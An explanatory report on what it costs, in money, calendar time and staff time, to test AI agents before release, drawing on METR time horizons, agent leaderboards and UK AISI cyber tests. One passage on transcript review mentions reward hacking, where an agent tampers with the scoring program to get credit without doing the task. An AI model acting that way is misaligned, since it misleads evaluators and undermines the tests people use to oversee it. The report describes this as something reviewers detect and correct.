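# Compute Cost and Wall-Clock Time as Constraints on Testing AI Agents Before Release

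## How agents are tested before release, and why the tests are slow and expensive

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, test each new model before they release it. Much of this testing now concerns agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that they can take many steps on a task without a human. Evaluators want to know, for example, whether an agent could break into a computer network or do the work of an AI researcher. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that many developers have committed to choosing a model's safeguards based on its measured capabilities.

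Some evaluators work for the developer, and others work for outside organizations such as METR, a nonprofit that measures how well agents work alone, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Outside evaluators depend on the developer for an access window, a period before release when they can use the model. A chatbot answers a test question in seconds, so a thousand-question test fits easily into any window, but an agent can work on one task for hours.

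### From first access to report

An evaluator first chooses tasks, usually ones with a clear end state that a program can check. In one task that Kwa and colleagues used, the agent writes a script to convert data from one format to another, which takes a skilled human 56 minutes. In another, the agent rewrites parts of a financial simulation for a graphics processor to speed it up, which takes a human eight hours.

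METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page updated as METR measures new models, describes the next steps. Staff connect the model to a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools, prompts and memory. With an unreleased model, they also have to set up access controls and debug an interface that nobody outside the developer has used. They then try the model on a small set of practice tasks, pick the scaffold that suits it and fix failures unrelated to ability. This work, called elicitation, aims to get a model to show its full ability, for example by improving its prompts and scaffold. If staff skip it, a model may fail because it lacks a working tool, and the test will understate what it can do.

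The main test uses a separate, larger set of tasks. METR launches six attempts at each task, about 1,000 in all. An attempt is one run of one agent on one task. The scaffold stops an attempt that passes a time limit or uses up its token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens the agent may use in that attempt. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads or writes, about four English characters each, and developers charge for the use of their models by the token.

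After the attempts end, the evaluator reads transcripts. METR looks for reward hacks, where an agent gets the score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the scoring program. Software and staff flag suspicious attempts, several reviewers check them, and the team corrects the scores where necessary. Staff also check whether the token budget was large enough, since an agent that ran out of tokens may have been close to succeeding. The evaluator then reports to the developer, which has to happen before launch if the results are to affect it.

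### How a time horizon is estimated

METR condenses these results into a time horizon, which is the task length at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. Estimating the horizon requires the agent's success rate on each task and the time humans took. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts by human professionals, totaling 2,529 hours, and took the geometric mean time of the successful attempts on each task. For 21 of the 169 tasks, they had no human attempts and relied on researchers' estimates.

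They then fitted a logistic curve, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five implies a β of about 0.86. An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would then succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks, about 36% of four-hour tasks and about 12% of twenty-hour tasks.

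According to METR, the figure measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time for which an agent can work unattended. METR adds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), also warned that many readers overstate how precise the measurements are. Estimates are less precise at the top of the range, and METR now marks any above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Measuring the strongest agents therefore calls for longer tasks, which generally mean longer attempts.

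Testing an agent before release takes money, calendar time and staff time. An evaluator can have plenty of one but too little of another, so each needs to be accounted for separately.

### Money: the cost formula

A first estimate of the bill is a product of five numbers:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × configurations × tokens per attempt × price per token

A configuration is one combination of scaffold, settings and token budget. An evaluator may have to test several to produce a capability curve, which plots success rate against the compute allowed, rather than a score at one budget. The last two factors represent inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model rather than train it. A developer that tests its own model doesn't pay the list price, but it uses the same hardware.

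The fourth factor is that the model rereads the whole history of the attempt at every turn. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold must resend the instructions, earlier commands, and their output each time. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens at turn 1, 4,000 at turn 2, and 400,000 at turn 200. The total over n turns is 2,000 × n(n + 1) / 2, or about 40 million tokens for 200 turns, of which only 400,000 are new. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total.

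Measurements of real agents fit this arithmetic. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instrumented ten agent applications and describe input that grows with the square of the number of turns. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software bugs and found that the agents used over 1,000 times more tokens than models did in ordinary conversations about code. Input accounted for most of the cost.

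Developers reduce this effect with caching. The server stores its intermediate work on a prompt and reuses that work at a lower price when the next prompt begins with the same text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million tokens of fresh input, $40 per million tokens of output and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the price of storing text in the cache for five minutes as 1.25 times the input price, which would be $10 per million tokens for this model. The table applies these prices to the agent above, assuming that the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each turn.

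| Turns | New tokens | Input tokens in total | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100,000 | 2.6 million | $21 | $2.50 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 10.1 million | $83 | $6 |
| 200 | 400,000 | 40.2 million | $326 | $16 |
| 400 | 800,000 | 160.4 million | $1,291 | $48 |

For a suite of 100 tasks, with five attempts per task and 200 turns per attempt, the formula gives a cost of about $8,000 with caching and $163,000 without. Testing four configurations would cost about $32,000 with caching. Even with caching, doubling the number of turns triples the cost.

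The discount also depends on how the scaffold handles the history. Chang and colleagues measured cache hit rates of up to 99% in applications that only add to the end of the history, and of 1% or lower in one that kept rearranging it. The discount is also lost when a command runs for longer than the cache entry lasts, because the next call is billed at the storage price for the entire history again. At turn 200, this costs about $4, compared with eight cents for a cached read. An agent that trains small models or compiles large programs could often exceed that limit, and its evaluator would do better to pay for the one-hour cache, which costs twice the input price to fill.

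Caching leaves the number of tokens unchanged, as *FlowPlan* (2026) notes, and this makes token budgets hard to compare. On the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, said that METR's limit was something like 8 million tokens per attempt and that caching ought to change how one counts them. The agent above would reach 8 million tokens after about 89 turns if every reread token counts, but only after 4,000 turns if just new tokens count.

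### Context compaction

A model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, also limits how much an agent can reread. The agent that adds 2,000 tokens per turn would fill a one-million-token window in 500 turns. Context compaction summarises earlier steps so that an agent can go on working past this limit. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives declining response quality in longer conversations as a second reason for compaction. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, compaction starts by default when the history reaches 90% of the window. UK AISI's *Compaction* describes alternatives to a summary, such as deleting all but the three most recent tool results or dropping the oldest fifth of the conversation.

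Compaction reduces the tokens an agent processes. With a 200,000-token window and a very short summary, the 200-turn attempt would process roughly 17 million tokens where it had processed 40 million. It does not reliably reduce the bill, because an edit to the early part of a prompt makes the cached work on everything after it useless. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, express the trade-off as a rule. Deleting B tokens pays off only if

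R × c × B > (1 − c) × S

where R is the number of calls still to come, S is the number of tokens after the deletion, and c is the price of a cached token as a fraction of the fresh price. In their example an agent deletes 1,000 tokens that have 5,000 tokens after them. With cached tokens at a tenth of the fresh price, the deletion pays only if more than 45 calls remain. At the Fable 5.2 ratio of one fortieth the same deletion needs more than 195.

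Yang and colleagues tested several compaction methods in over 20,000 runs of open models on software tasks. One common method replaces all but the last ten tool outputs with a placeholder. For the two models in the main comparison, it cut the cost by 19% and 25% when cached tokens were billed at full price, but raised it by 116% and 87% when they were billed at a tenth of that price. At the lower price, summaries written by a model raised the cost for two of three models. They cut it by 19% for the third, but that model also solved 7.8 percentage points fewer tasks. One reason costs can rise is that agents take more steps when information is missing. These were fairly small open models, and frontier models may cope better with a summary. Still, turning compaction on changes the agent under test, so evaluators should treat it as part of the configuration.

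### Why the bill is hard to predict

Even with a fixed configuration, nobody knows in advance how many tokens an attempt will use. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on every bug. The longest of the four attempts typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases attempts at the same task differed by a factor of 30. When they asked the models to forecast their own token use, the forecasts correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best) and were systematically too low. Models also tended to use more tokens on the bugs that all of them failed to fix than on those that all of them fixed. This is a problem for pre-release tests, where the interesting tasks are at the edge of a model's ability.

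Among attempts by the same model at the same bug in that study, accuracy rose a little with spending and then levelled off. However, the agents in these attempts stopped on their own, and most of the bugs take a human less than a few hours to fix. The finding therefore does not justify a low spending cap on harder tasks. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, models showed abilities with larger budgets that they had not shown with smaller ones.

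Besides tokens, testers must pay for a sandbox, an isolated computer on which the agent's commands run, and some tasks need expensive ones. In the automated machine learning application that Chang and colleagues studied, the sandbox with its graphics processors made up over 99% of the estimated cost. The five-factor formula may therefore leave out the largest cost in tests of AI research ability.

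### Why one attempt is not enough

An agent that succeeds at a task once may fail at it the next time. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and succeeded only some of the time on the rest.

Failures are the harder result to interpret. If an agent's true success rate on a task is p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with n straight failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

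p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 26% after ten attempts without a success, and 39% after METR's six. Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes 299 straight failures, and in general n straight failures rule out rates above roughly 3/n. Low rates matter because users can also make repeated attempts after release. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

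At $16 an attempt, 300 attempts at one task cost $4,800. The same assurance for each of 100 tasks would cost $480,000.

Evaluators avoid most of this expense when they want an average over many tasks. The logistic fit used to estimate a time horizon pools all the attempts, so six or eight per task can be enough. More attempts per task would do little to narrow the wide error bars on individual horizons. Kwa and colleagues attribute these largely to the choice of tasks, because two tasks that take humans equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Narrowing the error bars therefore requires more tasks. Pooling doesn't help someone who must show that a model cannot do one particular dangerous thing. Five hundred failures spread over 100 tasks are only five attempts at each, and five failures are compatible with a 45% success rate on that task.

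### Calendar time: the wall-clock rule

Wall-clock time is the time a test takes from start to finish, however many attempts run in parallel. It is at least the total agent-hours divided by the number of parallel agents, and never less than the length of the longest attempt.

A test with 100 tasks, five attempts at each and three hours per attempt takes 1,500 agent-hours. That is 30 hours with 50 agents running in parallel, or three hours with 500. Using 1,000 agents would make it no faster, because each step in an attempt depends on the one before. Adding hardware therefore can't make a test shorter than its longest attempt, and one attempt in the MirrorCode benchmark ran for 19 days. When attempts differ in length, the last to finish may also start late. But if a new attempt starts whenever an agent is free, the test takes at most the total agent-hours divided by the number of agents, plus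 the length of the longest attempt.

Running agents in parallel also has limits, because developers restrict how fast each customer may call a model and every agent needs its own sandbox. Chang and colleagues found that a typical sandbox peaked at about 0.8 gigabytes of memory, but one reached 28 gigabytes while it compiled and tested code. UK AISI's *Running Evals* lists Inspect tools that run tasks in parallel, split them across machines and retry those that crash.

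Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price, but it doesn't speed up the tools an agent uses. In half of the applications that Chang and colleagues measured, tools and other software took at least as much time as the model. In automated machine learning, experiments took 90% of the time, so a model 2.5 times faster would shorten a three-hour attempt by about 11 minutes. Anthropic also halves its prices for requests that can wait in a batch, but an agent that takes 200 turns would have to wait 200 times in a row.

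The 30-hour example assumes that the model stays the same, but before a release it often changes. Developers may replace the checkpoint, a saved version of the model, while testing is under way. Suppose a new checkpoint arrives after 20 hours, when the 50 agents have finished 300 attempts and are partway through 50 more. If the evaluator starts again, the test takes 50 hours in total, and 1,000 agent-hours go to testing a version that won't be released. If the evaluator continues with the old checkpoint, the results describe a different model from the one released. If the evaluator runs the remaining 200 attempts on the new checkpoint, it gets only two attempts per task, too few to tell whether it behaves differently. Staff may also need to adjust the prompts and scaffold they tuned to the first version.

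The large samples from the previous section look like a bigger problem for wall-clock time than for cost. Three hundred attempts at each of 100 three-hour tasks take 90,000 agent-hours, or 75 days with 50 agents running in parallel.

METR's 1,000 or so attempts should take about one day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, tasks turn out to need repair and people have to review the results.

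### Staff time

Much of the human work happens before any model is tested. Rein told AXRP that creating tasks, or finding real ones and adapting them, is currently the most expensive and difficult part of METR's measurements. He estimated that the human attempts for the main task set cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and expected the cost to rise steeply if tasks come to last weeks or months. He thought an agent's attempt at one of the longer tasks cost at most a tenth as much as paying a qualified person to do it.

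An evaluator can finish this preparation before an access window opens, unless the tasks turn out to be too easy for the new model. Elicitation and review cannot start until the model is available. A 200-turn attempt produces about 300,000 words of new text, so reviewers use software to choose what to read. Suppose the software flags one in ten of 1,000 attempts, and two reviewers each spend half an hour on every flagged attempt. That is 100 hours of work, or two and a half weeks for one person, and a larger computing budget does not shorten it. Language models can do part of the reading, but METR still has several people check the flagged attempts before it changes a score.

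METR says it cannot promise to cover every notable model because its capacity is limited. After its May 2026 update, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published time horizon.

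## What agent test suites cost: the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and other published bills

Developers and outside evaluators rarely publish what a pre-release test cost. System cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks, usually give success rates with little or no analysis of cost, as the security company Irregular notes in *When Success Rates Mislead*. The most complete public cost figures come from academics who tested models already on sale. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000.

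### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The nine benchmarks cover web navigation, software engineering, scientific research and customer service. In one, an agent repairs reported bugs in real software, and in another it handles an airline's customers. Kapoor and colleagues used one or two scaffolds per benchmark and ran each combination of model and scaffold once on each task. Running the tests in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines cut the testing time from weeks to hours.

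The average attempt cost less than $2. The logs hold about 2.5 billion tokens, or roughly 115,000 per attempt. These attempts were small by the standards of pre-release tests, since METR allows something like 8 million tokens per attempt.

The bill uses prices from 24 September 2025. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest, cost $0.10 and $0.40. Anthropic's current Claude Fable 5.2 has a list price about half that of Opus 4.1.

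The leaderboard has grown since. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, calculated a total cost of about $46,000 for 242 runs. A run is one model in one scaffold attempting every task in a benchmark. The table gives Ndzomga's figures for seven of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median run | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairs software | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
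| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces published research | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| GAIA | Answers questions by searching the web | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| Online Mind2Web | Uses websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SciCode | Programs scientific algorithms | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Serves airline customers | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | Solves programming contest problems | 307 | $56 | $276 |

A median-cost run on each of the seven totals $790, and the most expensive runs total $7,630. Testing a new frontier model will probably cost closer to the second figure, because the newest models tend to be the most expensive. Caching would lower the bill, since Ndzomga notes that the cost of the $2,829 run doesn't include a caching discount.

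Cost also limited what Kapoor and colleagues could test. They estimated that running Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, on Online Mind2Web, the most expensive benchmark, would cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined. They ran the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead, so Opus 4.1 has no score on that benchmark.

### When higher spending bought no better score

Cost and score are only loosely connected on the leaderboard's *GAIA Benchmark* page. An older version of the page than the one Ndzomga used lists 23 runs on the same 165 questions, at costs from $4.97 to $1,686, a factor of 339. Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort answered 25% correctly for $1,474, while o4-mini with low effort answered 58% correctly for $73. At the top of the table, Claude Opus 4 beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by one question and cost $543 more.

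Kapoor and colleagues found that on eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper run matched or beat the most expensive one. They also compared four models at lower and higher reasoning effort, which sets how much a model writes to itself before it acts. Higher effort gave an equal or lower score in 21 of 36 comparisons. On Online Mind2Web, one agent cost $1,577 and another cost $171, and the cheaper one scored two percentage points higher. With one attempt at each of 300 tasks, the standard error of such a difference is about four points, so the two agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable.

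These results are useful for choosing a model to buy, but they are weaker evidence of the most a model can do. The high-effort setting for the Anthropic models allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens, far fewer than raising a token budget from, say, one million to ten million would add. On six of the nine benchmarks, agents that used more tokens also scored higher, as models did with larger budgets in UK AISI's cyber tests.

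Part of the spread comes from the scaffold. The Open Agent Leaderboard, built on the Exgentic testing framework, compares five scaffolds with five models on six benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 73% of tasks at $8.54 per task in one scaffold, 66% at $4.39 in another and 62% at $3.78 in a third. In the third scaffold, Gemini 3 Pro also solved 62%, at $0.66 per task. Among these leading entries, cost varies by a factor of 2.3 between scaffolds running the same model and by a factor of 5.7 between models in the same scaffold. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports a 33-fold spread across all configurations on identical tasks, in a comparison that cost $22,000.

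Failed runs on the Open Agent Leaderboard cost 20% to 54% more than successful ones. A suite hard enough to find a new model's limit will produce many failures, so each attempt should cost more on average than in an easier suite.

### What eight repetitions would cost

The $40,000 covered one attempt per task in each configuration. Hugging Face calculates that eight attempts would cost about $320,000. Running each of the seven benchmarks in the table eight times with one expensive model would cost about $61,000.

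Hugging Face illustrates the need for repetition with TAU-bench, where an agent's score can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when it must succeed eight times in a row. If the agent had a 60% chance on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row on only 1.7% of them. The 25% score suggests that the agent, like GPT-5 in METR's tests, solves some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally. Even eight attempts are few for ruling out an ability, because eight straight failures are compatible with a true success rate of 31%.

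Repetition also leaves the scaffold the same. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used 29,923 attempts from the leaderboard to ask how well its rankings would hold up under other conditions. They measure this as reliability, the share of the variation in models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. With unlimited tasks it reaches a ceiling:

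reliability = V / (V + W / n)

Here V is the variance between models, W is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and n is the number of scaffolds. If V and W are equal and the evaluator uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 0.67, no matter how many tasks there are. Using four scaffolds would raise that limit to 0.8.

In the leaderboard's data, adding unlimited new tasks would improve the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.097. Repeating the existing tasks cannot improve it by more than that, because repeats average out only the luck in individual runs, while new tasks also average out the peculiarities of individual tasks. For ranking models, much of the extra $280,000 would therefore be better spent on testing more scaffolds.

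### Suites whose tasks run for hours

In tests of AI research ability, an agent must write code, train models and wait for the results. Several of these test suites have published costs, or enough published detail to calculate them.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 machine learning papers to replicate from scratch, with up to 12 hours and one A10, a mid-range graphics processor (GPU), for each paper. An attempt with OpenAI's o1 cost about $400 in tokens, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. Grading added $66 per paper with o3-mini as the judge and would have added about $830 with o1, roughly twice the cost of the attempt itself. Hugging Face estimates the complete evaluation at about $9,500.

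*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site for data science contests, and allows 24 hours for each. METR's RE-Bench has seven research engineering tasks with a limit of eight hours. *ResearchGym* (2026) covers five research tasks, at an estimated cost of over $300 in tokens and another $360 in GPU time.

| Suite | One pass | Limit per attempt | Hardware | Cost of one pass | What the cost refers to |
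|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 20 papers | 12 hours | One A10 | About $9,500 | o1, prices of March 2025 |
| PaperBench Code-Dev | 20 papers, code only | About 6 hours | No GPU | About $4,200 | o1, prices of March 2025 |
| MLE-bench | 75 competitions | 24 hours | One A10 | About $5,500 | o1-preview, with GPU time at $1.50 an hour |
| RE-Bench | 7 tasks | 8 hours | One to six H100s | $140 to $840 | GPU time only, at $2.50 an hour |
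| *ResearchGym* | 5 tasks | 12 to 24 hours | One GPU | Over $660 | Estimate from 2026 |

Each figure is for a single pass, and publishable results need several. Chan and colleagues normally made three passes, but they made 16 with o1-preview and 36 with GPT-4o. At Hugging Face's rates, the 16 o1-preview passes would cost about $88,000. The 36 GPT-4o passes would take up to 64,800 GPU-hours, or $97,200 excluding tokens.

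### Why cheaper tokens do not remove the floor

While an agent waits for a model to train, it uses no tokens, but the GPU still costs money every hour. One pass through MLE-bench takes 75 × 24 = 1,800 GPU-hours, or $2,700 at $1.50 an hour. During that pass, o1-preview used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens. The table shows the cost of those tokens at three rates, without caching.

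| Price list | Input / output price per million | Tokens | GPU time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | $15 / $60 | $2,813 | $2,700 | $5,513 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $1,620 | $2,700 | $4,320 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.10 / $0.40 | $19 | $2,700 | $2,719 |

Cutting the price by a factor of about 150 would only halve the bill. GPU prices fall slowly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that the price of hardware of a given performance falls about 30% a year. At that rate, the $2,700 would still be about $900 after three years.

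Test suites also have a minimum running time. If every attempt uses its full time, one pass through MLE-bench takes 24 hours with 75 machines and eight days with ten.

The agents in these studies did not always need the hardware and time that evaluators paid for. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of MLE-bench competitions without a GPU and in 8.7% with one. In a 36-hour trial on PaperBench, o1's score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and the finished code that agents submitted ran for only 5.5 minutes on average. Evaluators could have saved a lot of money on these models, but they would have had to know the results beforehand. A stronger agent would probably use more of the hardware and time, so old results are a poor guide to where the limits can be lowered.

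The alternative is to remove the training from the test. PaperBench Code-Dev grades the code without running it, which more than halves the cost. However, o1's scores on Code-Dev and the full PaperBench correlated only weakly (0.48), and Starace and colleagues recommend the cheaper version as a noisy preliminary signal.

Rate limits as well as money constrained PaperBench. Starace and colleagues at OpenAI also wanted to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet but could not finish because Anthropic restricted how fast they could call the model.

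### Ord's case that agents are becoming more expensive per hour of work

These bills show costs at one point in time. To plan for the next model, an evaluator also needs to know how costs are changing, which is disputed. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) asked how much agents cost per hour of human work they replace. An agent that needs $20 to reach a two-hour time horizon would cost $10 per hour of human work. The human engineers in METR's data cost about $120 an hour.

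METR told Ord that he could not answer the question from its total spending. It runs each model until performance stops improving, and sometimes far beyond that point, so the total includes an unknown amount of waste. Ord instead used a chart that METR had published with its GPT-5 results, which plots the time horizon against the money an agent may spend on each task. On each model's curve, he marked a sweet spot, where the hourly cost is lowest, and a saturation point, where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

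At the sweet spot, hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Agents cost far more near the limit of their ability, where Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour and o3 to $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a 45-minute horizon and $120 at two hours. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs both at the sweet spot and near the limit, which Ord considers moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. However, he had few models and did not plot their costs against release dates.

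Some of the highest figures depend on doubtful prices. Ord warns that METR seems to have used o1's prices to estimate the cost of OpenAI's newer models. o1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, while GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10, or six to twelve times less. If METR's chart did use the o1 prices, the figure of $120 an hour for GPT-5 would fall to between $10 and $20, which would considerably change the comparison with a human engineer.

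The method also overstates what a typical task costs. The chart's axis shows a spending cap per attempt, and an attempt that would exceed the cap counts as a failure. Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and spends $5 per human hour on every task it solves. Under the logistic curve used to calculate time horizons, it also solves about 23% of eight-hour tasks, at $40 each. A cap below $40 would turn those successes into failures and shorten the measured horizon. Ord's method would divide about $40 by two hours and get $20 an hour, four times the true cost. The error can also distort the trend across models, because its size depends on how each model's successes are spread over long tasks. Rein's estimate that an agent costs at most a tenth as much as a person on METR's longer tasks also suggests that Ord's figures are too high.

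### Larger tasks and falling prices

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes a more general objection. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, accepts that agents use more compute than they did, but points out that they also complete larger tasks, which take humans more work too. Spending is a warning sign only if it grows as a share of what a human would charge for the same work. Redwood suspects that this share mostly did not grow in 2025, but its charts use invented data to illustrate the idea, so they are not evidence either way.

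Gundlach and colleagues offer a partial test of whether larger tasks explain rising costs. They combined token counts with prices from April 2024 to November 2025 for three benchmarks in science, mathematics and software repair. The cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even though the tasks in each benchmark stayed the same size. On the science questions, higher spending accounted for roughly half of the measured progress. It mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified, the only one of the three that tests agents, but that estimate is based on a handful of models.

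The same study found that the price of reaching any given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Ben Cottier's talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* gives a range of 9 to 900 a year. Evaluations can become more expensive even as the price of a given score falls, because each new record takes more computation than the last. The decline is uncertain for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimated factor is 4.7 a year, with a 90% interval from 0.7 to 32, and a factor below 1 would mean that the price rose.

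METR has since introduced an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as a way to work out the point at which an agent starts to cost more than a person. The METR paper does not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 matches earlier performance with an average of 26% fewer steps, so results for older models may not carry over to newer ones.

### What the trend means for testing the newest model

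The objections to Ord matter most to companies that want to replace human work, because these companies can set a low cap, accept the cheap successes and give the rest to people. But an evaluator looking for the limit of a new model has to set the cap high enough for the hardest tasks the model can solve, so Ord's chart shows the relevant quantity.

On his figures, GPT-5 needed a cap of about $10 per attempt to reach a 45-minute horizon and about $240 to reach two hours. Whatever the correct token prices are, the cap grew 25-fold for a horizon 2.7 times as long. With 1,000 attempts, roughly the number METR uses, the maximum cost of a test would rise from $10,000 to $240,000, though the higher figure would be between $20,000 and $40,000 at GPT-5's own prices. Actual bills would be lower because many attempts end before the cap. An evaluator who stopped at $10 would have reported less than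 half of the two-hour horizon, and could not have told from those results where the curve would flatten.

Falling prices help mainly with later tests. If prices for agents also fell five- to tenfold a year, an evaluation that costs $320,000 at release would cost $32,000 to $64,000 a year later for a model with the same score. Cottier expects thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. He also warns against skipping it, because the same fall in prices soon gives many more people access to those abilities.

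## What small token budgets hide: the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests

An evaluator who caps the tokens in each attempt has to judge how many a new model can use effectively. UK AISI has studied this mostly with cyber tests. Many are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest require ten or more years of experience.

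### The experiment with Irregular

Larger token budgets used to add cost to these tests but make little difference to the results, because models lost track of earlier steps or failed to recover from mistakes. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes an experiment in which larger budgets did make a difference.

UK AISI and Irregular each tested models released up to and including November 2025 on part of their own private test suites. UK AISI limited each attempt to 50 million tokens, while Irregular limited turns to 1,000 instead. Both used context compaction.

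The two limits are similar in size because the token count includes reread history. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens per turn and rereads everything would use up 50 million tokens in about 220 turns. If it replaced its history with a very short summary each time the history reached 130,000 tokens, the threshold in a later UK AISI study, the same budget would last about 760 turns, and 1,000 turns would take about 66 million tokens.

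In both suites, success rates kept rising as the limits grew, and newer models gained more than older ones. Agents solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve those tasks. AISI concluded that recent models can make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow.

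At the 50-million-token limit, attempts cost about $10 on average, and none cost as much as $60. Irregular paid less than $1 per attempt for easier tasks, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 for a few. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost $3,500, less than half the token cost of o1's 20 PaperBench attempts.

UK AISI ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely, and it could not separate the scaffold's contribution to the gain from the models'. Models that ran in the same type of scaffold still gained different amounts, which suggests that the model matters.

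### The price of each further gain

UK AISI's success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so that each doubling of tokens added about the same number of percentage points:

s(B) = s(B₀) + g × log₂(B / B₀)

Here, s is the success rate, B is the budget, B₀ is a smaller starting budget, and g is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or 4.6 doublings, so g is about 5.4 percentage points. Another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

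The table shows the resulting price of one more success, assuming that every failed attempt uses its whole budget, successful attempts stop as soon as they succeed, and a million tokens cost $1, roughly the rate in UK AISI's long cyber attempts.

| Old cap | New cap | Success rate at old cap | Success rate at new cap | Cost per additional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 4 million | 5% | 10% | $34 |
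| 8 million | 16 million | 16% | 21% | $120 |
| 32 million | 64 million | 27% | 32% | $420 |
| 64 million | 128 million | 32% | 37% | $770 |

Each doubling of the cap nearly doubles the cost of an additional success, because most attempts still fail, and the failed ones run twice as long. A single attempt never costs more than $128 in this example, but running 70 such tasks with five attempts each would cost about $1,300 at a cap of 4 million tokens and about $32,000 at 128 million.

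### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

An explanation for this steady growth appears in UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026. For 78 cyber tasks of its own and 211 of METR's software tasks, the institute took the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved each task and compared them with the time a skilled human needs. The two are related by a power law:

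tokens needed = c × tᵃ

Here t is the human time, c is a constant, and the exponent a is between about 0.7 and 1. The longest task that a cap of B tokens allows is t = (B / c)^(1/a).

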